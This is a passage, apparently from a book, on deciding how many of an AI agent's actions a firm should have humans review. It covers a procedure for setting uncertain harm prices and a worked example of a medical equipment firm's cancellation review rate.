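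According to the book, nobody has estimated these parameters for a real deployment. It suggests logging an agent's actions for a week and noting which were reviewed and which did harm. The medical equipment firm would see fewer than one wrong cancellation in an average week, so it would need a much longer log to estimate how errors spread. The model also treats actions as interchangeable, but a firm that can rank its actions by risk would prevent more harm by reviewing the riskiest fifth than by reviewing a random fifth.

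### A procedure for contested prices

An operator can use these calculations to avoid settling disputes that don't affect its rules:

1. **State a range for every input.** This includes the catch rate, the review cost and the chance of harm, as well as the price of the harm itself. The range should be wide enough to test the operator's own optimism. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of teams of people and agents, adds a pessimistic case that combines its least capable agents with ten times the running cost of its most expensive ones. The case isn't based on observed data, and its purpose is to test whether the conclusions about agent-heavy teams hold up.
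2. **Find which actions switch.** The operator calculates the threshold at each end of the range and counts the actions whose error probability lies between them. It should change inputs together as well as singly, since two moderate errors in the same direction can multiply.
3. **Spend effort only on inputs that switch actions.** The value of perfect information sets the most that an investigation can be worth. The firm can leave its refund and file prices alone and look into what happens to patients after a wrong cancellation.
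4. **Record the choice.** The record should give the price, its range, who chose it and the review rate that follows.

The third step has an exception. If the range is wide because people disagree about values, more data may not narrow it, and someone with the authority to decide has to pick a figure. Feng and colleagues observe that the choice of error costs is subjective and lacks consensus, so researchers often plot a curve instead of reporting one result. The firm still has to choose one threshold for each kind of action, because an agent can't follow a curve.

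For cancellations, the firm might record that it used the government's VSL and guessed an average chance of death of 1 in 2,700, which gave a review rate of 33%. It should also record the prices at which each rule would change. A manager who later learns that wrong refunds attract fraud could then see at once that the low-risk refunds need a review only if the extra loss brings the total above $250.
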